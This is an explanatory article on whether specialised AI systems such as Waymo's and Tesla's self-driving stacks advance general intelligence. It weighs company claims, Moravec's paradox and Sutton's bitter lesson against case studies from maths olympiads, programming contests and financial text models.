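# Whether specialised AI systems such as self-driving stacks contribute to general intelligence

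## What is being asked, and the terms needed to ask it

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a loose name for AI that could do most human cognitive work about as well as people do. Researchers and companies disagree about whether AI systems that do only one job bring AGI closer. Self-driving cars are a good test case because they do a hard job on public streets with nobody at the wheel, and because the firms that build them have published a fair amount about how they work.

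In September 2026 Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, opened its driverless service to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, bringing its total to 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). The software that drives these cars cannot write a letter. Large language models have roughly the opposite abilities. In 2025 Google's Gemini Deep Think and an unreleased OpenAI model solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at the level of a human gold medallist, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026). But no such model steers Waymo's cars because, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), models that combine vision and language reason well about a scene but respond too slowly for real-time control and have too little spatial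 awareness on their own.

Each kind of system does something the other cannot, and it is unclear what either achievement implies about progress towards AGI. The two are also connected, since Waymo used Gemini, Google's general model, to train one component of its driving software.

### Specialised systems and general models

A specialised (or narrow) system does one task or one family of tasks. Bengio and colleagues give ranking search results, classifying animal species and playing chess as examples. The software that drives a robotaxi is also specialised. A general model learns from broad data, and people can use it for many unrelated tasks without rebuilding it for each. For example, the same Gemini model that helps with a Waymo car's harder street scenes can also summarise a contract.

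Experts disagree about which systems count as general-purpose AI. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) excludes self-driving cars from its research agenda because it classes them as narrow. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, an independent monograph (Kriuk, 2026), likewise groups the perception software of self-driving cars with chess engines and protein-folding systems. Bengio and colleagues apply the term "general-purpose" more broadly, to several models that control robots and to AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of biological molecules. They include AlphaFold 3 because developers can adapt models of this type to other tasks, such as predicting how proteins interact or designing small ring-shaped peptides.

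That kind of adaptability makes Waymo harder to classify than it first appears. The company adapts one large model to drive the car, simulate traffic, and grade the driving. All three tasks concern driving, so "specialised" is still the better word, but that depends on how broad a single family of tasks is judged to be. "General-purpose" is also a much lower standard than AGI. The earlier *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warned readers against confusing the two and noted that several existing systems already met its criteria for general-purpose AI.

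### What goes into a driving stack and what comes out

A driving stack is all the software that turns a vehicle's sensor readings into steering, braking and acceleration. The sixth-generation vehicle that Waymo (2024) presented had 13 cameras, 4 lidar units, 6 radar units and external microphones. Cameras supply colour and lettering, which the stack needs for traffic lights and signs; lidar measures three-dimensional shape with laser light; radar measures speed and works through rain, fog and dust. Waymo's stack also uses a detailed map and, according to a diagram in *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026), text prompts and the vehicle's own recent history. It produces driving actions and predictions of what other road users will do. In Tesla's stack, the input is far larger than the output. *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, a set of third-party notes on a 2025 talk by the company's AI chief, Ashok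 Elluswamy, lists seven cameras recording 36 frames a second, with the last 30 seconds kept in view. That makes 7,560 frames of five million pixels each, which are cut into patches of 25 pixels, so the cameras alone yield about 1.5 billion patches. With the route, motion and sound data, the notes put the whole input at 2 billion tokens, the small units in which a network handles data. The output is two tokens, the next steering and the next acceleration. The car then moves, the sensors pick up a changed scene, and the stack repeats the loop of perception, decision and execution described in *Large Multimodal Models for Embodied Intelligent Driving* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026). Some developers build the stack from separate parts and others train it as one network; Tesla switched from separate parts to one network, as Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more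 similar than people think* recounts.

### How one model's learning reaches another

*Pretraining* is the first and most expensive stage of training, in which a model learns patterns from a very large body of data. For example, Waymo (2026) built its driving simulator, the Waymo World Model, on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive three-dimensional environments. Genie 3 had already learned from an extremely large and varied collection of videos when Waymo adapted it to driving. Waymo notes that most simulators in the industry learn from scratch, using only recordings their owners made on the road.

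*Fine-tuning* means training an already trained model further on a narrower set of data to make it better at particular work. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a component that draws on Gemini's knowledge of the world and is fine-tuned on Waymo's driving data and tasks.

*Distillation* means training a small "student" model on the outputs of a large "teacher". Waymo's teacher models are too big to run in a moving car, so the company distils them into students that fit on the onboard computer and can respond in time.

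All three techniques relate to *transfer*, the change in performance on one task that training on another task causes. Transfer is positive if the other training helps and negative if it harms. Waymo's simulator is a plausible case of positive transfer. Because Genie 3 learned from ordinary video, the simulator can produce scenes that a fleet of taxis would almost never record, such as a tornado or an elephant on the road. Waymo's evidence is a gallery of simulations, published without figures comparing the simulator with one trained from scratch, so the size of the benefit is unknown. In this case a general model improved a driving tool, whereas the claim that driving systems bring AGI closer usually requires transfer from driving systems to general ones.

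### Kinds of input and output

A *modality* is a kind of input or output, such as text, images, sound, lidar points or motor commands. Waymo's simulator produces two modalities, camera images and lidar points, for the same simulated street. A system that handles more modalities is not necessarily more general. A text-only chatbot has far more uses than a driving stack, which handles several modalities but is used only for driving. Accordingly, the 2025 safety report did not require a model to handle several modalities to count as general-purpose. Adding modalities might still make a given model more general, which an experiment can test.

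A *vision-language model*, or VLM, takes images or video together with text and answers in text. Vanhoucke's talk slides, *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving*, show one answering whether a car could park at a certain spot on a Wednesday at 4 p.m. The answer was yes, for up to an hour. Inside a driving stack, the answer may be a warning. Waymo gives the example of a burning vehicle. The lanes ahead may be physically clear, so sensors that only measure free space would not detect the problem, but the VLM can send a signal that prompts the car to turn around or take another route.

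Developers want this ability because of the *long tail*, the many situations that are each rare but together common enough to matter for safety. In a talk published by AI Engineer, a Waymo speaker described a junction where the light was red but a traffic controller waved the car through. A large fleet will encounter such situations often, even if one human driver might never encounter them.

A *vision-language-action model*, or VLA, goes further by outputting movements for a robot or vehicle. Waymo's research model EMMA, which Vanhoucke also presented, fits this description. It builds on Gemini. It takes in camera video, a route command such as "turn left" and the vehicle's recent history, and outputs the points the car should follow next.

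A *world model* predicts how a scene will change, often in response to an agent's actions. An engineer can use the Waymo World Model to take a recorded drive in which the car yielded, make the car go ahead instead, and see what its cameras and lidar would have recorded. The driving software, rather than the world model, chooses the car's actions.

### Four senses of "contribute"

"Contributing to general intelligence" can mean at least four things, and a specialised system can contribute in one sense but not in another.

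A system may contribute *as a component*, when the trained system becomes part of a general one. Bengio and colleagues mention an AI system with access to a calculator app. The calculator improves the system's arithmetic without changing the language model or its training. Similarly, a general assistant that handed control to a driving stack whenever it needed to move a car would be able to drive, but its other abilities would not improve.

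A specialised system contributes *as training* when its data or its training improves a general model. Suppose a laboratory trained a general video model on a robotaxi firm's recordings, found that the model had become better at predicting how objects move, and then threw the firm's driving software away. Only the recordings would have contributed. Elluswamy said in his talk that Tesla's fleet can supply 500 years' worth of driving every day, but that most of it is boring, so the company uses triggers to pick out the parts worth collecting. Even with that much data, a general model might learn nothing from it that it could not learn from other video.

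*As support*, a specialised field can help through its methods, chips, people or revenue. Elluswamy is an example of support through people. According to *Tesla Full Self-Driving (FSD) / Autopilot*, an unofficial set of industry notes, he was the first software engineer Tesla hired for its driver-assistance programme, in 2014, and since late 2025 he has also led its work on the humanoid robot Optimus. He would bring what he learned from cars to that work even if Tesla reused none of its driving networks or recordings. Support through revenue is harder to judge. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports, from the regulator's data, that Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026. Fares on that scale could in principle help pay for research on general AI, but nearly half the miles carried no passenger, and we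 can't tell from a count of rides whether there is any profit to spend.

Finally, a specialised system may contribute only *as evidence* of how hard general intelligence is. If a driving company failed and deleted its code, it would leave nothing to build on, but its failure would still be informative. Success can be informative too, although people may disagree about what to infer from it. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, told Axios in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that deploying driverless cars safely at scale takes more than better AI. Waymo has worked on self-driving for more than 15 years. One reader may take those years as a sign that competence in an open, unpredictable setting is very hard to build, and so expect AGI later. Another may attribute them to the slow work of establishing that a car is safe, and keep roughly the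 same forecast for AGI. Such evidence may change people's estimates, but it doesn't make any general system more capable.

### Three views and where they part

One view is that systems which learn to drive are on a path towards general intelligence. Another is that general models are overtaking specialised systems and are increasingly the source of their abilities, so general models mainly help specialised systems rather than the other way round. A third is that generality is the wrong goal, and that how far a driving system is from AGI is a poor measure of its worth.

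People disagree partly over the word "general", which can refer to the range of tasks a system performs or to how readily it learns a new one. They also disagree about whether driving requires general intelligence or only enough sensors, maps and practice. The design of the stack matters because a single trained network might contribute something to general intelligence that a set of separately built parts does not. Experiments can test whether skill at driving transfers to other tasks. They can also help settle whether adding a modality, meaning a new kind of input such as lidar or a new kind of output such as steering, improves a model's other abilities or only adds one more thing it can handle.

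## The view that driving systems lead towards general intelligence

On 4 March 2026 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote on X that Tesla would be one of the companies to make AGI, and probably the first to make it in "humanoid/atom-shaping form". Kanchwala (2026), in *Elon Musk Claims Tesla Will Be Among First to Achieve AGI*, took "atom-shaping" to mean handling matter at microscopic scales. Musk did not explain the phrase, but it more likely means only that the machine would work on physical things, the way a chatbot works on text. His claim would still hold if another company reached AGI first in software.

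Musk expects Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot, to become generally intelligent. According to Kanchwala, he thinks the cars contribute because millions of them continuously collect data from the three-dimensional world, which laboratories that work only in software cannot easily get. This could lead to AGI only if three claims hold, any of which could be true without the others: that driving teaches a network something about the physical world, that a robot can use what the network learned, and that a robot able to use it is close to general intelligence.

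### What Tesla, Wayve and XPeng claim

Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's AI chief, has linked the car and the robot in conference talks since at least 2023. In his *CVPR'23 WAD Keynote*, Elluswamy (2023) said that the two already shared a few networks. One was the occupancy network, which divides the surrounding space into small cubes and estimates whether each one is occupied. It needs no list of object types, so it can detect an obstacle that nobody thought to label, which is as useful to a robot as to a car.

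By October 2025 Tesla was also sharing a simulator between its cars and its Optimus robot. *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* records a talk in which Elluswamy played generated video of Optimus walking through a Tesla factory. He said that the video came from the same neural network as the company's driving simulations, with some Optimus data added, and that the driving technology transfers "most seamlessly" to other robots.

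Elluswamy (2026), in *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, described cars, Optimus and "digital Optimus" as different forms of one robot. Digital Optimus is a program that operates a computer by looking at the screen and moving the mouse. All three take in a lot of sensor data, put out a few actions, and must handle rare situations. Digital Optimus is the part of the plan closest to the usual idea of AGI, because so much cognitive work happens at a screen, but Elluswamy presented no results for it. Tesla goes further on its *AI & Robotics* page than in any of these talks, stating its belief that AI for vision and planning, running on efficient chips, is the only way to a general solution for self-driving cars, two-legged robots "and beyond".

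Alex Kendall, chief executive of the British driving-software company Wayve, predicts in Ingenia's *Wayve is scaling self-driving AI around the world* that an AI which learns to handle objects will drive better as a result, "and vice versa". This is a forecast about a later stage of Wayve's business, since the company plans to license its software to carmakers first and robot makers afterwards. Kendall also uses "general" more narrowly in Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, where he speaks of a "general purpose intelligence" that can drive many different cars with different sensors. Such a model is more general than one tied to a single vehicle, but it still only drives. In an interview with SoftBank, which has invested in Wayve, the stated ambition is broader and covers the full range of tools and tasks in the physical world.

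XPeng, a Chinese carmaker, made a similar claim at its AI Day in November 2025. It said one model, VLA 2.0, would serve its cars, robotaxis and humanoid robot, IRON.

Wayve and Tesla gain commercially if people see driving as a step towards general intelligence. Understanding AI notes that both companies pitch themselves to investors as doing something radically new, inspired by laboratories such as OpenAI. Wayve raised $1 billion while promising "foundation models for autonomy", and optimism about self-driving has lifted Tesla's share price. This incentive is a reason to look for evidence that the companies didn't select, though it doesn't make their claims false.

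### What a network could learn from driving

A driver has to perceive a scene, predict what other people will do, and act, and mistakes have real consequences. In Elluswamy's best example, a motorway recording, the car ahead of a Tesla began to spin and slid out of the Tesla's path, towards a barrier. A system that only projected the car's motion forward would have detected no danger. The Tesla braked at roughly four metres per second squared before the other car reached the barrier. The other car then hit the barrier and bounced back into the lane.

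Elluswamy takes this as a sign of intelligence, because the network had to anticipate the rebound. Alternatively, Tesla's training data may contain enough skids for the network to have learned to brake whenever it detects one, without understanding why. A single clip picked for a talk can't show which explanation is right, but testing the network on collisions unlike any in its training data could.

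The next step in the argument is that text lacks all this. A written account of a skid leaves out almost everything the cameras recorded, and nobody learns how a car responds to the brakes by reading about it. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, supports a similar conclusion by comparing the amounts of data in vision and in text. But if the aim is to learn how objects look and move, the fleet's advantage may be fairly small, because a model can also learn this from other video. Elluswamy told his 2023 audience that Tesla's world model could learn from any video, including YouTube and phone clips. Genie 3 had learned that way before Waymo adapted it.

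The fleet also records driving actions, which is a better reason to consider its data special. A YouTube clip may show a car swerving, but it doesn't record how far the driver turned the wheel. Tesla's recordings contain both the video and the controls, so the company can use the same data to train a driving network, which takes in a scene and outputs an action, and a simulator, which takes in a scene and an action and outputs the scene that follows. Elluswamy says even bad driving is useful for the simulator, since it has to reproduce unusual situations too. This is probably the strongest form of Musk's point about data, because the recordings show what happens when a machine does something, which video alone rarely does.

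Still, a driving system controls only steering and acceleration, and it is meant to avoid touching anything but the road, while Optimus will have to grip, push and lift objects. Recordings of traffic contain almost nothing about how hard one can squeeze an egg, but they contain a lot about how a scene changes as a camera moves through it, which should help a robot walk across a room. The robot videos in Elluswamy's talks fit this, since they show Optimus walking through a factory and turning left or right on command.

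### Moravec's paradox and the order of evolution

An older idea in robotics also supports the view, although Musk and Elluswamy did not appeal to it in the statements above. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, observed in *Mind Children* (1988) that computers could fairly easily match adults at draughts or on intelligence tests, but could not match a one-year-old at seeing and moving around. What people find easy is often hard for machines, and vice versa, which researchers now call Moravec's paradox. Moravec's explanation was that natural selection has worked on sight and movement for hundreds of millions of years, so we do them very well and without noticing the effort. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, by his guess, and we are not especially good at it.

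In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, argued that engineers should start with simple robots that function in the real world and build up from there. Vertebrates appeared around 550 million years ago and writing less than 5,000 years ago. Brooks inferred that sensing and reacting must be the hard part, and that reasoning and language would be fairly simple to add once a machine could sense and react. By that logic, a car that copes with a crowded street is closer to general intelligence than a program that proves theorems.

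Later developments fit Moravec's observation better than Brooks's advice. Language models reached gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad, while Waymo, after more than 15 years of work on self-driving, still finds that general models have too little spatial awareness to steer a car. Seeing and moving did turn out to be hard, but language models learned mathematics without first learning to move, so engineers evidently don't have to follow evolution's order. Evolution had to keep every animal alive at every stage and had no books to learn from, whereas engineers could start with what people had already written. A defender of Brooks can answer that people with bodies wrote those books, so a language model inherits some of what those bodies learned. That may well be true, but a machine that can pick up reasoning second-hand still does not need to learn to drive first.

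How long evolution took to produce a trait is also a poor measure of its difficulty. Even a trait that is simple to build can appear late if earlier environments didn't select for it.

Even if sensorimotor skill is the harder part of intelligence, as Moravec's paradox suggests, a machine that masters one such skill doesn't necessarily gain the rest. Humans didn't evolve to drive, but a teenager can learn in some tens of hours because she can already judge distances and guess what a pedestrian is about to do. A network trained on centuries' worth of driving data from a fleet of cars may be learning to drive without acquiring the older abilities that let a person learn quickly.

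The paradox supports a more limited conclusion. If AGI must include physical work, sight and movement are likely to be among the last obstacles, and companies that operate self-driving vehicles are working on part of that problem. The paradox gives no reason to start with driving if AGI means only the work people do on a computer.

### What Tesla has shown of the link to Optimus

The public evidence for sharing between Tesla's cars and Optimus consists mainly of statements and generated video. Neither talk that showed the Optimus videos compared scores for robot models trained with and without driving data, which would measure transfer. The videos do suggest that one network can produce plausible footage for both machines, but Tesla also added recordings from Optimus, so it is unclear how much the driving data improved the robot footage. The videos also come from a simulator, whereas the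 hard part for a humanoid is choosing what to do with its hands.

The evidence of generality is better within driving. Elluswamy says that Tesla had no Chinese training data when it first shipped its software to China, and he showed a car there reversing along a narrow mountain road until it found a place for an oncoming vehicle to pass. But in Tesla's *Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), from April, he described the European version as the same architecture and training procedure with more European data. He expected unsupervised driving elsewhere to need data from each region too. If local recordings still help a system trained on American roads drive in Europe, adapting it from a car to robotic hands will presumably need much more new data.

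Tesla's plans for Optimus also suggest that the company doesn't expect the robot to get its job skills from the cars. Musk said on the April call that the robot would start with basic skills in the factory and build up from there. By October, according to News.at's *Musk konzentriert sich auf Roboter und autonomes Fahren* (2026), Tesla was making its first robots but still changing parts of the design, and Musk thought customers might receive some in about a year. He also described plans for an "Optimus academy" where the robots would learn to carry out tasks. A visual system shared with the cars could shorten that training.

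All this rests on Tesla's driving record, which is also shorter than the size of its fleet suggests. UA.News' *Tesla* (2026), citing the news site Electrek, reports that the robotaxi service had driven nearly 2 million miles without driver supervision by the end of September. Waymo had passed 200 million. Most Teslas with the software run the supervised version, which requires a driver to watch the road. Their recordings are useful for training but don't show that the system can drive unsupervised.

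### Methods, chips, staff and revenue

Driving research could also bring AGI closer without passing on any trained network, most plausibly through its methods. Tesla, for example, sets triggers to find rare events in its fleet's driving. According to *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, it also runs small networks that look for a particular kind of scene, and compares the driving model's predictions with what then happened. This comparison is the most general of these techniques because it finds events that no engineer thought to search for and would work for any system that makes predictions.

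Tesla's testing method can also be used outside driving. The driving network picks an action, the simulator generates what all eight cameras would see next, the network responds to that, and the cycle repeats. Engineers can rerun a drive from a year ago in which the car got too close to a pedestrian and check whether newer software leaves more room. They can also alter a recorded drive, for example by making a car that stayed in its lane cut across the Tesla's path. With enough simulated driving, a network can practise by trial and error without hitting real people.

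Driving companies were early to this idea. In 2023, Elluswamy showed generated video that changed when he asked the car to keep its lane or leave it. The same year, Wayve introduced GAIA-1, which creates driving videos from video, text and action inputs, according to NVIDIA's *Riding the Wayve of AV 2.0, Driven by Generative AI*. It is less clear whether general AI needed their help. In the case of Genie 3 and Waymo, the method came from outside the driving industry.

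Chips offer a more direct connection, at least in principle. In October 2025 Musk said Tesla was training its networks on a mixture of Nvidia hardware and AI4, the computer it designed for its cars. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk claims Tesla's new AI5 chip is 40x more performant* reported a plan to make more of the successor chip, AI5, than Tesla needed and to use the surplus in data centres at xAI, Musk's company that develops the Grok language models. Chip design for cars would then support a general model. But xAI was relying mostly on Nvidia chips at the time. Tesla's earlier effort to build its own training computer, Dojo, is another reason for caution. In 2023 Elluswamy expected Dojo to start production within about a month and to help make Tesla one of the world's top computing platforms. In April 2026 Musk said the company had begun to discuss ideas for Dojo 3.

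People also carry knowledge between projects, as Elluswamy does by leading both the car and the robot work. According to 李 in *特斯拉VP：五年内，自动驾驶和人形机器人将“彻底融入日常生活”*, a Chinese account of a July interview, Lars Moravy, Tesla's vice president of vehicle engineering, named three advantages the company has in humanoid robots: mass manufacturing, the design of motors and actuators, and "real-world AI". Only the last concerns intelligence, while the other two would help Tesla make many robots cheaply.

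Car sales also fund much of the research. Citing the company's results, 苏 (2026) reported in *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华”* that Tesla's spending on research and development rose 69 per cent to $2.76 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Car sales and related income brought in $20.56 billion, nearly three-quarters of total revenue. The driving software seems to help sell the cars, but it doesn't account for all of that income, since people bought Teslas before the cars could steer themselves. Tesla had 1.74 million active subscriptions to its supervised driving system, and more than 75 per cent of new cars delivered in North America came with one. If Optimus succeeds, drivers will have paid for part of it, but a company that sold phones or advertising could fund a robot in the same way.

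### The AI5 chip and the demands of the two tasks

Tesla's choice of chips gives some indication of how hard it thinks driving is compared with running a humanoid. On 22 November 2026 a Tesla owner asked Musk when AI5 would appear in new cars. Musk replied that the chip was going to Optimus and that the cars would stay on AI4, which was "enough to solve superhuman driving", according to Teslarati's *Tesla eyes AI5 chip as exclusive Optimus trait, not needed for self-driving* (2026). On Tesla's April call he had similarly said he expected AI5 to go into Optimus and data centres because it was "not immediately needed in the car", though he added that the cars would probably switch at some point.

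A humanoid probably needs more onboard computing power than a car does. The gap could be large, since *Musk Says Tesla's AI5 Chip Is for Optimus, Not Your Car* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, by Tesla's figure, a single AI5 chip has about ten times the computing power of AI4. If Optimus needs that much, driving is the smaller problem, and solving it would leave most of the robot's problem unsolved. It could still help with the part the two problems share.

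However, a chip shortage may explain the split. Musk introduced AI5 as a chip for cars, and as recently as January 2026, according to Faisal, he wrote that it would make them "almost perfect". Motori Magazine's *Tesla AI5 a Optimus, auto ferme ad AI4* cites reports from Taiwan's chip industry that Tesla won't have enough AI5 chips for its cars before 2028. Tesla delivers about 1.6 million cars a year, while the first robots will need only thousands of chips. The companies involved haven't confirmed the reports, but if the reports are right, Tesla would have to give the chip to the robot first even if its cars would benefit from it.

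There are signs that they would. UA.News' *Musk says Tesla will not install AI5 chip in cars* reports that the driving model on AI4 has 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) and that Musk blamed limited computing power for the delay in a new on-screen view of the road. Tesla once expected its previous computer, Hardware 3, to be enough for unsupervised driving, but in April Musk conceded that it was not, mainly because it has one-eighth of AI4's memory bandwidth. Centrum.cz's *Tesla dá svůj nejvýkonnější čip robotům. Řidičům podle Muska stačí starší hardware* (2026) recalls that episode and notes that Tesla has yet to prove that its customer cars can drive safely without supervision on AI4.

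XPeng did the opposite, putting four of its Turing chips in the robotaxi it announced in November 2025 and three in its humanoid. A robotaxi needs spare computing capacity in case a chip fails at speed, whereas a robot on a factory floor can often just stop, so neither company's choice cleanly measures how much intelligence each task takes. Musk's decision is weak evidence that driving is the easier task, and it doesn't indicate how much a robot can learn from a car.

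## The view that general models overtake and supply specialised systems

People who hold this view think ability mostly transfers from general models to specialised systems, whereas Musk expects it to transfer from cars to robots, and from robots towards AGI. They argue that ability comes mainly from broad data and a great deal of computing power. A team that works on one task can beat general models for a while with hand-made rules, its own data and clever search, but then a stronger general model does as well without any of these. The team has to give up or rebuild its product on the new model. On this view, a driving stack uses general AI but contributes little to it.

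This view holds both that general models overtake specialised systems and that they supply those systems with abilities. The second claim can be true without the first, since a general model might supply parts to a specialised system for decades without replacing it.

Cost is part of the appeal of general models. A specialist team's work benefits one field, while a single round of training can improve a general model in many. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists gains over the previous version in coding, operating a computer, long office tasks, and mathematical and scientific reasoning.

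### What the bitter lesson claims

People often defend this view by citing *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a short essay by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that can use more and more computing power eventually prove the most effective by a large margin. Researchers tend to work as if their computing power were fixed, so they try to improve systems by building in what they know about a subject. According to Sutton, this always helps at first, but computing gets cheaper so quickly that methods that can use much more of it pull ahead in slightly more time than a typical research project takes. The built-in knowledge can even hold a system back by making it more complicated and harder to scale up.

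His main examples are games. The program that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess. Search also succeeded in Go 20 years later, this time combined with learning from self-play. In speech recognition, statistical methods outperformed systems built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract, and computer vision researchers stopped using hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes.

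Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" is about general methods, not general models. Search and learning are general because people can apply them to almost any problem, but each of the winning systems he cites did one job. The 1997 chess program, for example, could only play chess. His lesson therefore counts against a driving stack full of hand-written rules, but not against a driving-only network trained on an enormous amount of driving.

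Sutton's essay supports the view in this section only if a model gets better at a narrow task by learning from broad data than by spending the same computing power on data from the task itself. The essay offers no evidence for that. It also fits language models a little awkwardly, since they learn from what people have already written, and Sutton wanted agents that "can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered". Settling whether general models do overtake specialised ones requires looking at cases.

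### Mathematics

The International Mathematical Olympiad gives school students six problems worth seven points each. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that two specialised systems scored 28 of the 42 points that year, one point short of a gold medal.

AlphaProof handled algebra and number theory. It works in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. A version of Gemini first translated about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean. AlphaProof then trained itself by trying to prove or disprove them, and each verified proof strengthened the language model at its core. During the contest, it kept training on variations of the problem it was attempting until it found a full solution. According to the AlphaProof paper, *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning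 with Reinforcement Learning*, the system solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including the hardest in the competition. AlphaGeometry 2, which combined a Gemini-based language model with a symbolic deduction engine, solved the geometry problem within 19 seconds of receiving a formal statement of it. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems.

People had to translate the problems into formal language by hand, and some solutions took up to three days, while students get two sessions of four and a half hours. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reports that, a year later, a version of Google's general model worked from the official problem text, wrote its proofs in ordinary language and finished within the students' time limit. It scored 35, and *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless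 score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) notes that OpenAI's model got the same score.

The rise from 28 to 35 points is weak evidence by itself, because it amounts to one more problem solved and the problems change every year. The change in working conditions is better evidence, since Google's general model took hours where the specialised pair had taken days, and it did not need anyone to translate the problems. But human graders had to read Gemini's proofs, whereas Lean guarantees that a proof it accepts is correct.

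By July 2026 the olympiad was so easy for the leading systems that it could no longer separate them. The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026) reports that Huawei and Xiaohongshu, the Chinese company behind the RedNote app, both announced perfect scores, which only seven of the 666 human contestants achieved. The investor Deedy Das reported perfect scores for four more systems he had tested himself. Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026) points out that the olympiad's organisers graded only the two Chinese entries, while AI agents based on Claude graded the other four.

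One of Das's four came from Axiom Math, a start-up that also builds a specialised prover for Lean, so the specialists haven't disappeared. *AxiomProver solves Putnam 2025* (Zhao, 2026) reports that this prover solved eight of the 12 problems in the Putnam, a very hard contest for university students, before the contest ended, and the other four over the following days.

Research problems are now a more useful test. Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*, reports that in June 2026 the best model got six or seven of ten problems right in a set written to measure usefulness to mathematicians. By August OpenAI was claiming solutions to ten problems whose main result nobody had improved for at least a decade. An internal version of Astra, its next major general model, had produced them for less than $2,000 each. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical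 computer science*, adds that OpenAI did not disclose how many other problems it had spent that much on without success. The published proofs come with versions in Lean, the checker that the specialised systems relied on, so general models have taken the lead in mathematics partly by adopting it.

### Programming contests

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) allows a closer comparison, because OpenAI ran a specialised system and a more general one on the same problems. The contest has six problems worth 100 points each, with partial credit for subtasks and a limit of 50 submissions per problem.

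OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes the system the company built for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. OpenAI trained its general reasoning model, o1, further on difficult programming problems and added a selection procedure designed by hand. The resulting system, o1-ioi, wrote 10,000 candidate programs for each subtask, generated test inputs and grouped the programs that gave identical outputs. It then scored the groups, using a method OpenAI had tuned on earlier years' problems, and submitted programs from the best ones, starting with the hardest subtask. The system got 213 points, about the middle of the human field. Fifty submissions picked at random would have averaged 156 points, so the selection procedure added nearly 60.

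OpenAI later gave the same six problems to o3, a newer general model, which scored 395.64, above the gold medal threshold of about 360. Instead of using the elaborate procedure, the company had o3 generate roughly 1,000 programs per problem and submitted the 50 on which it had spent the most computation. o3 had also learned part of the old procedure without anyone designing it in. When a solution was hard to check, it would write a second program that was slow but simple and compare the two programs' answers. On Codeforces, a programming contest website, o1 was rated 1673, o1-ioi 2214 and o3 2724.

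OpenAI concludes that large-scale reinforcement learning made the hand-built strategy unnecessary. It ran o3 after the contest but says the model's training data ended before the problems appeared. A bigger difficulty is that o3 had much more training than o1, so the result shows that a stronger model can win without the strategy, but not that the strategy would no longer have helped.

The procedure OpenAI had dropped probably would have helped. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) added a procedure much like it to gpt-oss-120b, a general model that anyone can download. Their procedure generates many solutions, groups them by behaviour and ranks them, and it was enough for gold on the 2025 problems. General models also reached gold level in a contest for university teams that year. Lin and Cheng (2025) report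 in *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* that a version of Gemini Deep Think did so two months after the model's success in mathematics.

In 2026 a specialised system moved ahead again. In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Nemotron-3-Ultra, a general model from the chip company NVIDIA, on solutions to contest problems. Their system generated programs in five rounds, using the score from each round to guide the next. During the 2026 contest it scored 535.4 of 600, while the best human scored 498.27. It kept to the contestants' time limit but used far more computing power than they had, up to 760 high-end processors. The organisers did not supervise the run.

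That system started as a general model and learned from solutions written by another, GLM-5.2. With one attempt per problem, GLM-5.2 still did better than the fine-tuned model, earning 66.0 per cent of the points on the 2025 set compared with 59.4 per cent. The specialised system's record came from repeated attempts with feedback, which someone could presumably add to GLM-5.2 too.

Ficek and colleagues found a clearer advantage for specialisation in model size. They also trained a small model that uses 3 billion of its parameters at a time. Specialised training raised its score with one attempt per problem from 21.7 to 48.5 per cent, slightly above the 45.5 per cent scored by the untuned Nemotron-3-Ultra, which uses 55 billion at a time. A specialised model that does the same work with a fraction of the computation would suit self-driving cars, where the model has to run on board.

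### Finance

*BloombergGPT* (2023) tested the premise that Sutton's essay leaves out. Bloomberg, a financial data company, expected high-quality financial text to improve results on financial tasks, and trained a 50-billion-parameter model on a mixture of financial and general text. Within months, *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (Li, Chan and colleagues, 2023) compared that model with GPT-4, which had no special training in finance. The comparison took BloombergGPT's scores from its own paper and used the same number of worked examples in each model's prompt.

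| Task (score out of 100) | GPT-NeoX (earlier general model) | BloombergGPT | GPT-4 | Small model trained for the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of news sentences | 45 | 51 | 86 | 84 |
| Sentiment towards a named company or topic | 50.6 | 75.1 | 88.1 | 87.1 |
| Classifying commodity headlines | 73.2 | 82.2 | 86.0 | 95.4 |
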